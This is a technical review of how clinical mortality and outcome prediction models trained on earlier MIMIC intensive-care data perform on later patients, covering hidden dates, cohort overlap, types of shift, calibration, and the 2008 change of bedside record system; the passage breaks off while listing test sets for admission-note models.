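# Clinical prediction models trained on one MIMIC release and tested on later intensive care patients

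## The MIMIC releases, their dates and the measures of reliability

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death before discharge. Researchers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes they know, and a hospital would then use it on later patients. Those patients may be older or sicker, treatments may have changed, and staff may record measurements in different software. *Temporal distribution shift* refers to such changes over time in the patients, the recorded data, the outcomes or the relations between them. To find out how much these changes affect a model's performance, researchers use *temporal validation*, which means testing the model on patients treated later than those it was fitted to. A *frozen model* is one applied without retraining, retuning or adjusting its outputs.

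Much of the public evidence comes from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a series of databases of the hospital's de-identified patient records. Anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can access them through PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data. The two widely used releases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, cover successive but overlapping periods. A researcher can therefore train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones from the same hospital, but it takes some work to ensure that the two groups are separate and that the test patients are in fact later.

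### What each release contains

*MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes records of over forty thousand patients who stayed in the hospital's intensive care units (ICUs) between 2001 and 2012. The records cover demographics, vital signs at roughly one reading an hour, laboratory results, medications, procedures, free-text notes and deaths. *Improved survival of cancer patients admitted to the ICU* (2018) gives the exact span as June 2001 to October 2012, so the first and last years are incomplete. The data come from two bedside record systems, Philips CareVue until 2008 and iMDsoft MetaVision after the units switched that year.

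*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to MIMIC-III, which starts in 2008, takes its bedside data from MetaVision alone, and adds emergency department patients who were never admitted to an ICU. Its end date depends on the version, so one MIMIC-IV study may include three more years of patients than another, including patients from the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Release | Years of care | Bedside system | Size | What remains of the real date |
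|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III v1.4 | 2001–2012 | CareVue, then MetaVision | 38,645 adults and 7,875 newborns | Time of day, weekday, rough season |
| MIMIC-IV v1.0 to v2.2 | 2008–2019 | MetaVision | 73,181 ICU stays (v2.2) | A three-year range |
| MIMIC-IV v3.0 and v3.1 | 2008–2022 | MetaVision | 94,458 ICU stays of 65,366 people (v3.0) | A three-year range |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both include admissions from 2008 to 2012. The curators gave every patient a new random identifier for MIMIC-IV, so researchers cannot use identifiers to match patients across the two databases.

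The sources of death records also differ between releases. MIMIC-III took deaths outside the hospital from a federal Social Security file. MIMIC-IV did not include these deaths at first, but version 2.0 added them from state records. Johnson and colleagues report that this raised the number of ICU patients with a date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. The added records alone would sharply raise the measured rate of death within a year of discharge, so death in the hospital is a safer outcome for comparisons across releases.

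### Hidden dates and anchor-year groups

Privacy rules forbid publishing real dates of care, so both releases add a random offset to all of a patient's dates, which moves them to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. Each patient has one offset, so the intervals between their events stay the same. In MIMIC-III the offset also preserves the time of day, the weekday and the approximate season, but it hides the year completely. Researchers who need the year have to request it, and Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) signed a special data use agreement to get it for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. They point out that earlier work on the public files relied on a *year-agnostic split*, a random division into training and test patients that ignores when their care took place. The public files do allow a coarse division by time, because they show which bedside system each stay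 came from: CareVue stays date from 2001–2008 and MetaVision stays from 2008–2012. The order of patients within each group is lost.

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022) explain in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* that the year proved more useful than the weekday, which MIMIC-III had kept, because it lets researchers study how practice changes. MIMIC-IV therefore scrambles weekday and season and releases an approximate year. Every patient has an *anchor year*, which is a shifted year such as 2153, and an *anchor-year group*, which is the three-year range containing the real year that the anchor year stands for. The five groups are 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 and 2020–2022.

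The MIMIC project's own documentation works through a case. A patient has the anchor year 2153 and the group 2008–2010. An admission dated 2153 took place in 2008, 2009 or 2010. An admission dated 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011, and one dated 2155 between 2010 and 2012. In general:

$$\text{earliest possible year} = \text{first year of the group} + (\text{shifted admission year} - \text{anchor year})$$

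The latest possible year is two years after that. Further admissions do not narrow this three-year window. Each patient has a single group for all admissions. If the patient in the example came back in shifted year 2162, the database would still list them under 2008–2010, although the hospital treated them on that return between 2017 and 2019.

Sorting patients by the shifted dates recovers almost none of their real order, because the offsets spread them over a century while the true dates span only fifteen years. For example, a patient who arrived in 2009 with an offset of 150 years would appear in 2159, while one who arrived in 2018 with an offset of 100 years would appear in 2118 and be sorted first.

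Two recent papers show how this can trip up a reader or an author. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, ordered MIMIC-IV patients by the "randomized time" of their first hospitalization, then put the first 70% in the training set, the next 10% in a validation set and the last 20% in the test set. This looks like a temporal split and is in effect a random one. The authors don't claim otherwise, and since every patient lands in exactly one set, their results are fine as year-agnostic results. (They give 2008–2019 as the span of version 3.1, which runs to 2022.)

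Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, knew that the offsets scramble the order and tried to reconstruct approximate dates, so that admissions after 1 January 2019 could form the test set. Their supplement describes combining the month and day of the shifted admission date with "the real admission year", which they take from the anchor-year column. According to the documentation, that column holds a shifted year between 2100 and 2200, and the shifted month and day carry no information about the real date either. Followed literally, this method would place every admission after 2019 and leave no training data. The paper reports 79,148 training and 22,615 test cases for its main prediction task, so the code presumably did something different, perhaps using the year groups. Even then, 1 January 2019 falls in the middle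 of a three-year range, so no method can split the admissions exactly at that date. Ross and colleagues warn that their MIMIC dates are approximate, and their split is not a strict temporal validation.

### Cohorts that share no patients

There are three workable ways to keep earlier and later patients apart, each with its own hole.

PhysioNet offers a CareVue subset of MIMIC-III that has no patients in common with MIMIC-IV version 2.0. Johnson and colleagues kept only stays recorded in CareVue, which limits the data to 2001–2008, and then removed the 6,636 people who also had a hospitalization in MIMIC-IV. The curators point out that this removal leaves a group with too many deaths, because anyone who returned to the hospital after 2008 had survived the earlier stay. *Lactate as a predictive biomarker and therapeutic target* reports 23,692 MIMIC-III patients from 2001–2008 after excluding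 those shared with MIMIC-IV. If that is the same subset, there were about 30,300 patients before the exclusion, and a true death rate of 10% would become roughly 12.8%. A model trained on the subset would therefore overestimate the risk of death for reasons unrelated to any change in medicine.

A second problem with the subset is that newer versions of MIMIC-IV may include some of its patients. The curators checked for shared patients against version 2.0, which ends in 2019, so someone treated in 2005 who next came back in 2021 would be in both the subset and MIMIC-IV version 3. There are probably few such people, but they could affect designs like the one in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), which compares 34,154 CareVue stays with 93,679 MIMIC-IV stays reaching to 2022. Researchers also often train on the later data and test on the earlier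 data. *OmniTFT*, a forecasting model for ICU patients, was trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on the CareVue subset. This is a fair test on an unfamiliar period, but it can't show what happens to a model as it ages.

Another approach is to train on MIMIC-III and test only on MIMIC-IV stays that must have happened after MIMIC-III ended. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained on 7,762 MetaVision patients from MIMIC-III and tested on 21,682 MIMIC-IV patients, using only stays whose earliest possible year was 2013 or later. This rule is cautious, because it excludes a stay that could have happened in 2012, 2013 or 2014 even though two of those years fall after MIMIC-III ended. Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024), in *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, had trouble with the same imprecise dates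 when they used the earliest possible year to find MIMIC-III admissions inside MIMIC-IV. This flagged many admissions that were not in MIMIC-III, so they also had to match on diagnoses, procedures and length of stay.

Filtering by stay can leave the same patient in both the training and test sets. If someone was in the ICU in 2010 and again in 2015, Pike's date filter keeps the 2015 stay for testing, but the 2010 stay is in the training data. A simple remedy for training patients from the MetaVision years is to drop every MIMIC-IV patient who has any admission with an earliest possible year of 2012 or before. This removes everyone the two releases could share from 2008–2012, but it leaves a smaller test set with fewer returning patients.

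The cleanest way to separate earlier from later patients is to use the year groups within MIMIC-IV. All patients share one set of identifiers, so a researcher can check that no one appears twice. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, kept each patient's first ICU stay if it lasted at least 48 hours. They developed their models on the groups from 2008 to 2016 and held out 6,142 stays from the 2017–2019 group and 4,753 from the 2020–2022 group. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) also uses only first ICU stays. This approach excludes data from before 2008, and its date boundaries are approximate. A first stay can fall in a calendar year adjacent to its patient's group, so Uddin and colleagues describe results by group rather than by calendar year.

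If a researcher trains a model on one full release and tests it on the other, the same admission can appear in both sets. A flexible model can partly memorize its training patients, so these duplicates can make it look more accurate than it is on new patients. If a model misclassifies 5% of the patients it has seen and 15% of those it hasn't, a test set in which 40% of the patients are duplicates would show an error rate of 11%. A reader could not detect the problem from that figure alone. The shared admissions also come from the same years as part of the training data, so they reduce the time gap that the test is supposed to measure. *A generalizable and interpretable model for mortality risk stratification of sepsis patients* (2023) used timing to remove duplicates from MIMIC-IV. *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients* develops a model on data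 from 2008–2019 and runs a "temporal" test on MIMIC-III data from 2001–2012. These ranges overlap, so shared patients will be in both sets unless the researchers remove them.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let $x$ stand for the recorded inputs for a patient and $y$ for the outcome, with $y=1$ for death and $y=0$ for survival. Each period has its own joint distribution of the two, and one can factor it in two ways:

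$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P_{\text{old}}(x) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, an ICU might start admitting more patients over 80, while an 80-year-old with given readings remains as likely to die as before. A model that had learned the true $P(y \mid x)$ would still give correct risks. Real models only approximate it, and they tend to be least accurate for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, so covariate shift can still make their predictions worse.

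*Label shift* is a change in how common the outcome is: $P_{\text{old}}(y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(y)$ while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Take sepsis as the outcome. In a bad winter the share of ICU patients with sepsis doubles, but septic patients look the way septic patients always did, and so do the others. If $\pi$ is the outcome's overall frequency, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{new}}(0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{P_{\text{old}}(1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(0 \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

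Everyone's log-odds move by the same constant. The order of patients by risk doesn't change at all, while every stated risk is now off.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between a patient's data and the outcome: $P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$. For example, after a better treatment arrives, patients with the same readings on admission die less often. *Improved survival of cancer patients admitted to the ICU* reports that survival rose at the Boston hospital between 2002 and 2011. This is concept drift to the extent that survival improved among patients who looked equally ill in the record, and covariate shift to the extent that the hospital admitted healthier cancer patients. Overall death rates do not show how much each contributed.

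In practice these changes occur together, and the model's input $x$ includes only what is in the record. The 2008 switch from CareVue to MetaVision changed the measurement codes overnight, so a model could receive entirely new inputs even though the patients were no different from those of the week before.

### Ranking and stated risk

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every predicted risk doesn't change the AUROC.

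*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed outcome rates: among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should die. Two common scores respond to ranking and calibration at once. For $n$ patients with predicted risks $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

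Lower values are better for both measures. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and its penalty grows without limit as the predicted risk of an event that occurred approaches zero.

Now take ten patients, of whom two die, and three models.

| Model | Risk given to the 2 who die | Risk given to the 8 who live | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
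| B | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Model B ranks the patients perfectly, but it predicts 6.6 deaths where there were two. Its Brier score and log loss are both worse than those of model C, which gives every patient the average risk. B would be excellent for sorting patients by risk, but a doctor who used it to decide whose risk exceeds 50% would select all ten.

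Real MIMIC data show a similar pattern. Ross and colleagues' study predicted whether patients' vital signs would be stable over the next 12 hours. The model with the highest AUROC on MIMIC-IV (0.882) had a Brier score of 0.106, while a model built from decision trees had a slightly lower AUROC (0.869) but a Brier score of 0.081. The outcome occurred in 12.2% of cases, and assigning every case that risk would have scored 0.107, so the first model's probabilities were hardly more accurate than a constant.

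If a model gives every patient the average death rate as their predicted risk, its Brier score is 0.106 when 12% of patients die and 0.056 when 6% die. Lower scores are better, so a Brier score can improve over the years merely because fewer patients die, and so can log loss. Ross and colleagues saw this effect when they lengthened their forecast, because the outcome became rarer and the Brier score fell even though the task became harder.

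To see which way the risks are wrong, researchers fit a small logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = a + b \,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $b$ is the *calibration slope*, ideally 1, and $a$ is the *calibration intercept*, ideally 0. If three groups of 100 patients have predicted risks of 25%, 50% and 75%, and 10, 25 and 50 of them die, the slope is exactly 1 and the intercept is −1.10. The predicted risks have the right spread but are all too high. A positive intercept would mean they were too low. If the predicted risks are instead 10%, 50% and 90%, and 25, 50 and 75 patients die, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5. The model predicts the right total number of deaths, but its individual risks are too extreme. A slope above 1 would mean they were too moderate.

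Some researchers estimate the calibration intercept with the slope fixed at 1, which measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Others estimate the intercept and slope together. The two intercepts can differ a lot when the slope is far from 1, so comparing them across papers is unwise without checking which one each paper reports.

### Two comparisons, and why one of them can mislead

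If a frozen model has an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients from its own period and 0.63 on patients from ten years later, the drop may not mean that the model has decayed.

In a hypothetical ICU, some patients have a 5% risk of death and the others 40%, and a model assigns those risks correctly. In the early period the unit has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk patients, and the model's AUROC is 0.77. Later the hospital cares for most low-risk patients on ordinary wards, so the ICU has 200 low-risk and 800 high-risk patients, and the AUROC falls to 0.63. The predicted risks are still correct. The AUROC falls because it compares patients who died with patients who survived, and in a smaller share of those pairs the patient who died was high-risk and the survivor low-risk. This is pure covariate shift, a change in the case mix, and retraining on the same inputs would not restore the AUROC to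 0.77.

If newer patients happen to be easier to rank, a frozen model's AUROC can also hold steady or rise even though the model does not capture relationships that have changed since it was trained.

Comparing the old model with one trained on recent patients, using the same later test set, resolves the ambiguity. In the two-group ICU, the recent model would also score 0.63, so there was no decay. If it had scored 0.70, the hospital would lose 0.07 by keeping the old model. Nestor and colleagues designed their MIMIC-III study to allow this comparison. They trained one model on data from 2001–2002 and tested it on every later year. They also trained new models each year, either on the previous year only or on all years so far.

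Both of their ways of retraining make the recent model hard to compare with the old one, because the training sets differ in size. Data from the previous year alone are the most relevant, but they cover few patients, so the recent model may do worse for that reason. The full history gives the recent model more patients than the old one had, so it may do better even if nothing has changed. A fair test trains both models on similar numbers of patients or measures how much the number matters. The comparison with old patients is still worth reporting, since a hospital can use it to see what performance to expect now, whatever the cause. But a drop in AUROC between two periods is evidence of a worse model only when a newer model does better on the same patients.

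## The 2008 change of record system within MIMIC-III

When Nestor and colleagues first measured drift in MIMIC-III using the real years of care, the biggest break they found came after the 2008 switch from CareVue to MetaVision, when several models lost much of their ability to rank patients by risk. The break had little to do with patients or treatments.

### How a model loses its inputs overnight

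MIMIC-III labels each bedside measurement with a numeric item code. According to MIMIC's *d items* documentation page, the two record systems had separate sets of codes. Heart rate is item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. CareVue also let staff type in item names freely, so misspellings and synonyms created several codes for one measurement. The full dictionary of item codes has 12,487 entries. Results from the hospital's laboratory database are in a different table with their own codes, which did not change with the bedside system.

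If a researcher gives every item code its own column and trains a model on stays up to 2007, the model learns how the heart rates in column 211 relate to death. It learns nothing from column 220045, which is empty for every training patient. When a patient arrives in 2008 with a heart rate of 130, the reading goes into column 220045, where it has no effect on the prediction, and column 211 stays empty. Blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate move to new columns in the same way.

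The model still produces a risk estimate because researchers fill in missing values before running it. Nestor and colleagues used three columns for each measurement: the latest value carried forward, a marker for whether staff took the measurement in that hour, and the time since they last took it. When there is no earlier value to carry forward, *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), a public program for preparing MIMIC-III data, fills in the patient's own average, or the average of the training patients if the patient has no reading at all. A MetaVision patient has no readings in the CareVue columns, so a model trained on CareVue data receives average values and markers showing that no measurements were taken, even if the patient is in severe shock.

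Both papers call this concept drift, but it is closer to an extreme covariate shift, in which the new inputs resemble nothing in the training data. The relation between heart rate and death need not have changed.

### The study with real years of care

Nestor and colleagues used each patient's first ICU stay if the patient was over 15 and the stay lasted at least 36 hours, which left 21,877 stays. They took 181 vital signs and laboratory measurements from the first 24 hours of each stay, averaged them by the hour, and added seven columns of demographic data.

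The models predicted either death in the ICU, which happened in 7.4% of stays, or a stay of more than three days, which happened in 47.1%. The 36-hour minimum leaves at least 12 hours between the last input and the outcome. Without such a gap, the inputs can include emergency treatment of a patient who is already dying, which makes the model appear better at predicting death than it is.

The researchers prepared the measurements in four ways:

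- The raw version keeps all 181 item codes separate. More than 90% of its hourly values are missing.
- Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress correlated columns, turns the raw data into 68 numbers per hour.
- An automatic method matches the written description of each code to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies.
- The grouped version relies on clinical knowledge. The researchers sorted the 181 codes by hand into 68 concepts, converted the values to common units and averaged them.

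White blood cell count, for example, combines items 861, 1127 and 1542 from CareVue with item 220546 from MetaVision. Some groups also merge codes within one system, such as MetaVision's separate codes for finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose. Grouping reduced the share of missing values to 78%.

The researchers tested four types of model on these data. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest averages many decision trees. The other two, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) and a GRU-D (gated recurrent unit with decay), are neural networks that process the hours in sequence. The GRU-D also has a built-in way of handling gaps between measurements.

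The researchers tested each combination under the three training schemes described earlier: a model trained on 2001–2002 patients and then left unchanged, a new model each year trained on the previous year's patients, and a new model each year trained on all earlier patients. For comparison, they also ran the usual split, which ignores the year.

### Raw codes against grouped concepts

The AUROCs are for predicting death in the ICU. The yearly figures come from models retrained each year on all data up to that point and tested on the following year, from 2003 to 2012. The largest drop is the difference between the 2003 score and the lowest later score.

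| Model | Raw: yearly average | Raw: largest drop | Raw: year-agnostic | Grouped: yearly average | Grouped: largest drop | Grouped: year-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

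The drop of 0.29 occurred in a random forest that was fully retrained every year. Retraining could not help at the changeover because no earlier year contained MetaVision codes, and CareVue stays made up most of the training data for some time afterwards. Most of the models trained on raw codes did not recover quickly. The GRU-D began to recover after about two years of MetaVision data.

Models trained on principal components of the raw data scored consistently lower than those trained on the raw codes. The automatic UMLS mapping partly preserved the performance of logistic regression and the GRU-D, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover with it.

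Performance dropped less for predictions of a long stay. The random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with grouped concepts. Logistic regression's largest drop was 0.11 with raw codes, but with grouped concepts it performed better in every later year than in 2003.

The year-agnostic columns show what a researcher with only the public files would have reported. On raw codes, the random forest scores 0.82 in a random split, against a yearly average of 0.76. The random split hides the problem because it puts patients from both record systems into the training set, so the model learns both sets of codes. With grouped concepts, the two scores are 0.86 and 0.85.

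Only the random forest shows that near-match. With the same grouped concepts, the random split exceeds the yearly average by 0.04 for logistic regression and the GRU-D, and by 0.07 for the LSTM. Training size probably explains some of this gap, since models in the random split trained on half the cohort, about 10,900 stays, while the model tested on 2003 trained on only about 2,200.

### Translating the codes automatically

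Two years earlier, Gong, Naumann and colleagues (2017) had treated the same changeover as a translation problem in *Predicting Clinical Outcomes Across Changing Electronic Health Record Systems*. They needed to know only which record system was used for each stay, not its real year. Naumann (2018) describes the work in detail in *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks*.

Their inputs were counts of each event in a patient's first 24 hours. They left out the measured values so that differences in coding would stand out, and added only SAPS II, an established score of how ill a patient is. Software for reading clinical notes then matched each item's description to UMLS concepts. For "ankle brachial index left", their chosen method keeps "ankle brachial index" and "left" and discards the shorter matches "ankle", "brachial" and "index".

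Before translation, 36% of the CareVue items (2,118 of 5,875) also appeared in MetaVision. After translation, 56% of the CareVue concepts (2,052 of 3,660) did. When training and test patients came from the same system, translation lowered AUROC by at most 0.008.

The researchers then trained a logistic regression on CareVue patients and tested it on MetaVision patients. The model predicted whether an ICU stay would last longer than 11.3 days, with a 24-hour gap after the last input. It scored 0.70 with all CareVue items, 0.74 with only the items in both systems, and 0.77 with the translated concepts.

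The most informative result is the rise from 0.70 to 0.74 after dropping the CareVue-only items, which recovered more than half of the difference. Dropping them stops the model from putting weight on columns that will be empty, but adds no information about the new patients. For death in the hospital, the translation helped less, by about 0.01 or more. SAPS II may explain this, since it still provided information about severity after the changeover, whatever happened to the other codes.

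Nestor and colleagues found that their hand-made groups were more robust than this kind of automatic mapping, but making them takes expert labour. Wang and colleagues published an extended set that sorts 269 raw codes into 104 concepts, along with limits for implausible values. They acknowledge that manual curation makes it hard to add new measurements, and another hospital's record system would need its own list.

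The result also relies on some hindsight, because the researchers had both code lists when they drew up the groups. A hospital could do the same before it switches systems, since it would have the new list by then. Unannounced changes are harder to catch. In 2004, four years before MetaVision, staff suddenly began to record item 6702, a mean arterial blood pressure, far more often. The code stayed the same, so mapping codes would not have revealed the change.

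### The record system as a substitute for dates

Two later papers trained models on CareVue patients and tested them on MetaVision patients, which does not require knowing the real admission years. Each excluded patients who appear in both systems.

In *Deep Kernel Learning for Mortality Prediction in the Face of Temporal Shift*, Rios and Abu-Hanna (2021) looked at calibration as well as ranking. They predicted death in the hospital from 17 variables recorded over the first 48 hours, using 9,646 CareVue stays for training, 1,763 for validation and 7,689 MetaVision stays for testing. Their baseline was an LSTM that processes the 48 hours both forwards and backwards. Their model passes the output of the same kind of network to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases each prediction on how closely a patient resembles the training patients. When a patient resembles none of them, the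 prediction should move towards the average risk, and they hoped this would prevent overconfident errors.

| | Baseline: CareVue to MetaVision | Baseline: random split | Deep kernel: CareVue to MetaVision | Deep kernel: random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.739 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| Brier score | 0.109 | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| Calibration intercept | 1.97 | −0.36 | 0.66 | −0.07 |
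| Calibration slope | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.18 |

The two models ranked the newer patients about equally well. The difference of 0.007 is well within the variation between training runs. Across ten runs of the baseline, the standard deviation rose from 0.002 on CareVue validation patients to 0.028 on MetaVision patients. Validation on the older data was therefore almost no help in predicting which run would do best on the newer patients.

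The deep kernel model was clearly better calibrated than the baseline, but its calibration was still poor. Based on each model's calibration intercept and slope, a predicted risk of 1% for MetaVision patients corresponds to an observed risk of about 38% for the baseline and about 7% for the deep kernel model. The baseline gave most patients a risk close to zero, and its Brier score of 0.109 is barely better than the 0.115 obtained by assigning everyone the cohort's average risk of 13.2%. Rios and Abu-Hanna report that their model showed no significant miscalibration in the random split, but the interval for its slope there runs from 1.06 to 1.30, which excludes 1 and means that its predicted risks were slightly too moderate.

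D'Hondt, Ashby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, predicted acute kidney injury and readmission to the ICU, which they expected to be harder to predict than death or length of stay. They used a 15-layer neural network with 83 inputs to predict acute kidney injury within seven days of ICU admission. Its AUROC was 0.86 in a random split and 0.70 when they trained on CareVue and tested on MetaVision. For readmission, they used an existing set of seven models covering different time windows, whose AUROCs fell by between 0.01 and 0.03.

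The kidney model had only 24,347 training stays from the CareVue period, compared with about 33,700 in the random split. D'Hondt and colleagues found that it was still improving when it had all the available data, so some of its 0.16 loss would have disappeared with more CareVue patients. The readmission models stopped improving at around 24,000 stays, and the CareVue period supplied 26,682, so training size probably does not explain their smaller loss.

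Urine output may also explain part of the loss. Adding it to the kidney model raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.86 in the random split, so a change in how staff recorded it could substantially reduce the model's performance. Urine output is also part of the definition of kidney injury, so the outcome itself could have changed with the record system. The study was designed to measure the total loss from a change of setting and does not attribute that loss to one cause.

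### How much of the loss was medical change

The best evidence comes from Nestor and colleagues, who tested raw and grouped inputs on the same patients in the same years, so any change in treatment or case mix affected both versions. The random forest lost 0.29 with raw codes and 0.06 with grouped concepts, so roughly four fifths of its loss came from how the data were coded. The share was over nine tenths for logistic regression, about three fifths for the GRU-D and about two fifths for the LSTM. These figures are rough because grouping also reduces missing values and improves models that never cross a changeover, as the year-agnostic scores show.

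Some of the remaining 0.06 drop reflects chance rather than medical change. If the stays were spread evenly over the years, each test year had around 1,800 stays and 135 deaths. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. The worst of nine later years would fall about 0.03 below the first on average, even if nothing had changed. The grouped forest's scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 across the ten test years, which is about what chance alone would produce. The LSTM's drop of 0.13 is too large to attribute to chance.

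In the deep kernel study, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.857 on CareVue validation patients to 0.739 on MetaVision patients, even though the study's 17 variables already combine codes from both systems. Some of the renaming probably survived inside those variables, so the fall isn't a clear counterexample. The Glasgow coma scale scores a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses, and the benchmark that Rios and Abu-Hanna used gives each distinct label a separate column. The benchmark has 76 columns, or 59 without the 17 that mark filled-in values. The twelve numeric variables, two levels of capillary refill and every possible coma score would need only 42. The extra columns suggest that the two systems worded the same response differently and that each wording got its own column.

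A break in the coma scores would hurt a model's performance. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) found in *Rethinking clinical prediction*, an earlier version of their study, that the Glasgow coma scale alone kept an AUROC above 0.77 for as long as staff recorded it.

The direction of the calibration error also suggests that better treatment was not the main cause. In Gong and colleagues' cohort, in-hospital mortality fell from 10.7% among CareVue patients to 8.9% among MetaVision patients. If better treatment had been the main change, a frozen model would have overestimated the newer patients' risk. Both of Rios and Abu-Hanna's models underestimated it, the baseline by a wide margin. This error could occur if signs of severe illness were missing from the newer patients' data. It could also occur if more of the newer patients were sicker in ways the 17 variables do not capture, which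 the study cannot rule out.

Apart from the break in 2008, Nestor and colleagues saw models with little training data decline gradually from year to year, which is a sign of slower change. In the 2018 version, a random forest trained on grouped data from 1,982 patients from 2001–2002 scored 0.744 on patients from 2012, about 0.11 below the average of the forests they later retrained every year.

However, the retrained forests had data from far more patients. When Nestor and colleagues cut the old forest's training set from 1,982 patients to 220, its score in 2012 fell to 0.692, so having nine times as many patients had raised the score by about 0.05. If another tenfold increase raised it by the same amount, training size would account for about half of the 0.11 difference, leaving 0.05 or 0.06 over a decade for everything else.

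The retrained models' scores barely improved between 2003 and 2012, even though the training set grew tenfold. Nestor and colleagues took this as a sign that predicting death needs little data. But the extra patients may have helped, with ageing data cancelling the benefit. These explanations are hard to separate in MIMIC-III because its record system changed partway through. MIMIC-IV is better for comparing retraining policies because all its bedside data come from MetaVision.

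## Admission notes and diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV

A model that reads doctors' notes doesn't depend on item codes, because "heart rate 130" reads the same whichever bedside system the unit uses. But between the two releases, the MIMIC curators changed how they blank out names and dates in the notes, and the hospital adopted a new coding system for diagnoses and procedures, which text models often have to predict. Grundmann and colleagues trained language models on MIMIC-III notes and tested them without further training on several parts of MIMIC-IV, which partly separates the effects of these changes.

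### Four predictions from one note

The tasks come from a MIMIC-III benchmark that van Aken and colleagues built in 2021. It cuts an "admission note" out of each discharge summary by keeping only the sections a doctor could have written on arrival, such as the chief complaint, medical history, medications and physical exam. From this text a model predicts four things:

- the diagnosis codes the patient will have at discharge, cut to their first three digits
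- the procedure codes, cut the same way
- the length of stay, as under 3 days, 3 to 7, 7 to 14, or more than 14
- death in the hospital

MIMIC-III patients have an average of 11 diagnosis codes and 4 procedure codes, out of many hundreds. The score for both code tasks is the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each code, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. An "ICD+" version of each task adds four-digit codes and the words in each code's name to the labels.

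Grundmann and colleagues tested three models. PubMedBERT was pretrained on 14 million abstracts of medical papers. CORe started from a similar model and was trained further on MIMIC-III notes and published case reports. ProtoPatient learns a prototype, or typical patient, for each diagnosis code, along with the words that matter most for that code, and compares each new note with the prototype.

### Finding the old patients in the new release

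Some MIMIC-IV notes were in the training data, so the researchers had to find them without shared identifiers. They first set aside the CareVue subset, which has no patients in MIMIC-IV. That left 23,294 MIMIC-III patients with 32,140 admission notes to look for in MIMIC-IV.

The earliest possible year alone flagged too many admissions, so the researchers also looked for pairs of admissions with the same diagnoses, procedures, length of stay and time of day on arrival. Both releases preserve the time of day to the second. Two patients might both arrive at 14:32:07, but they are very unlikely to also share a dozen diagnosis codes and the same length of stay. The researchers compared random passages from the paired discharge notes and found no false matches.

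Together, the two methods found 99.37% of the remaining subset. A search of only MIMIC-IV's ICU tables would have missed about 3,000 of the MIMIC-III patients.

The matches allowed five test sets:

- **MIMIC-III test:** the benchmark's original test notes, as a baseline.
- **Same notes:** those test notes that also appear in MIMIC-IV, with the new privacy marks.
- **All ICU:** every ICU admission in MIMIC-IV, including some the models trained on.
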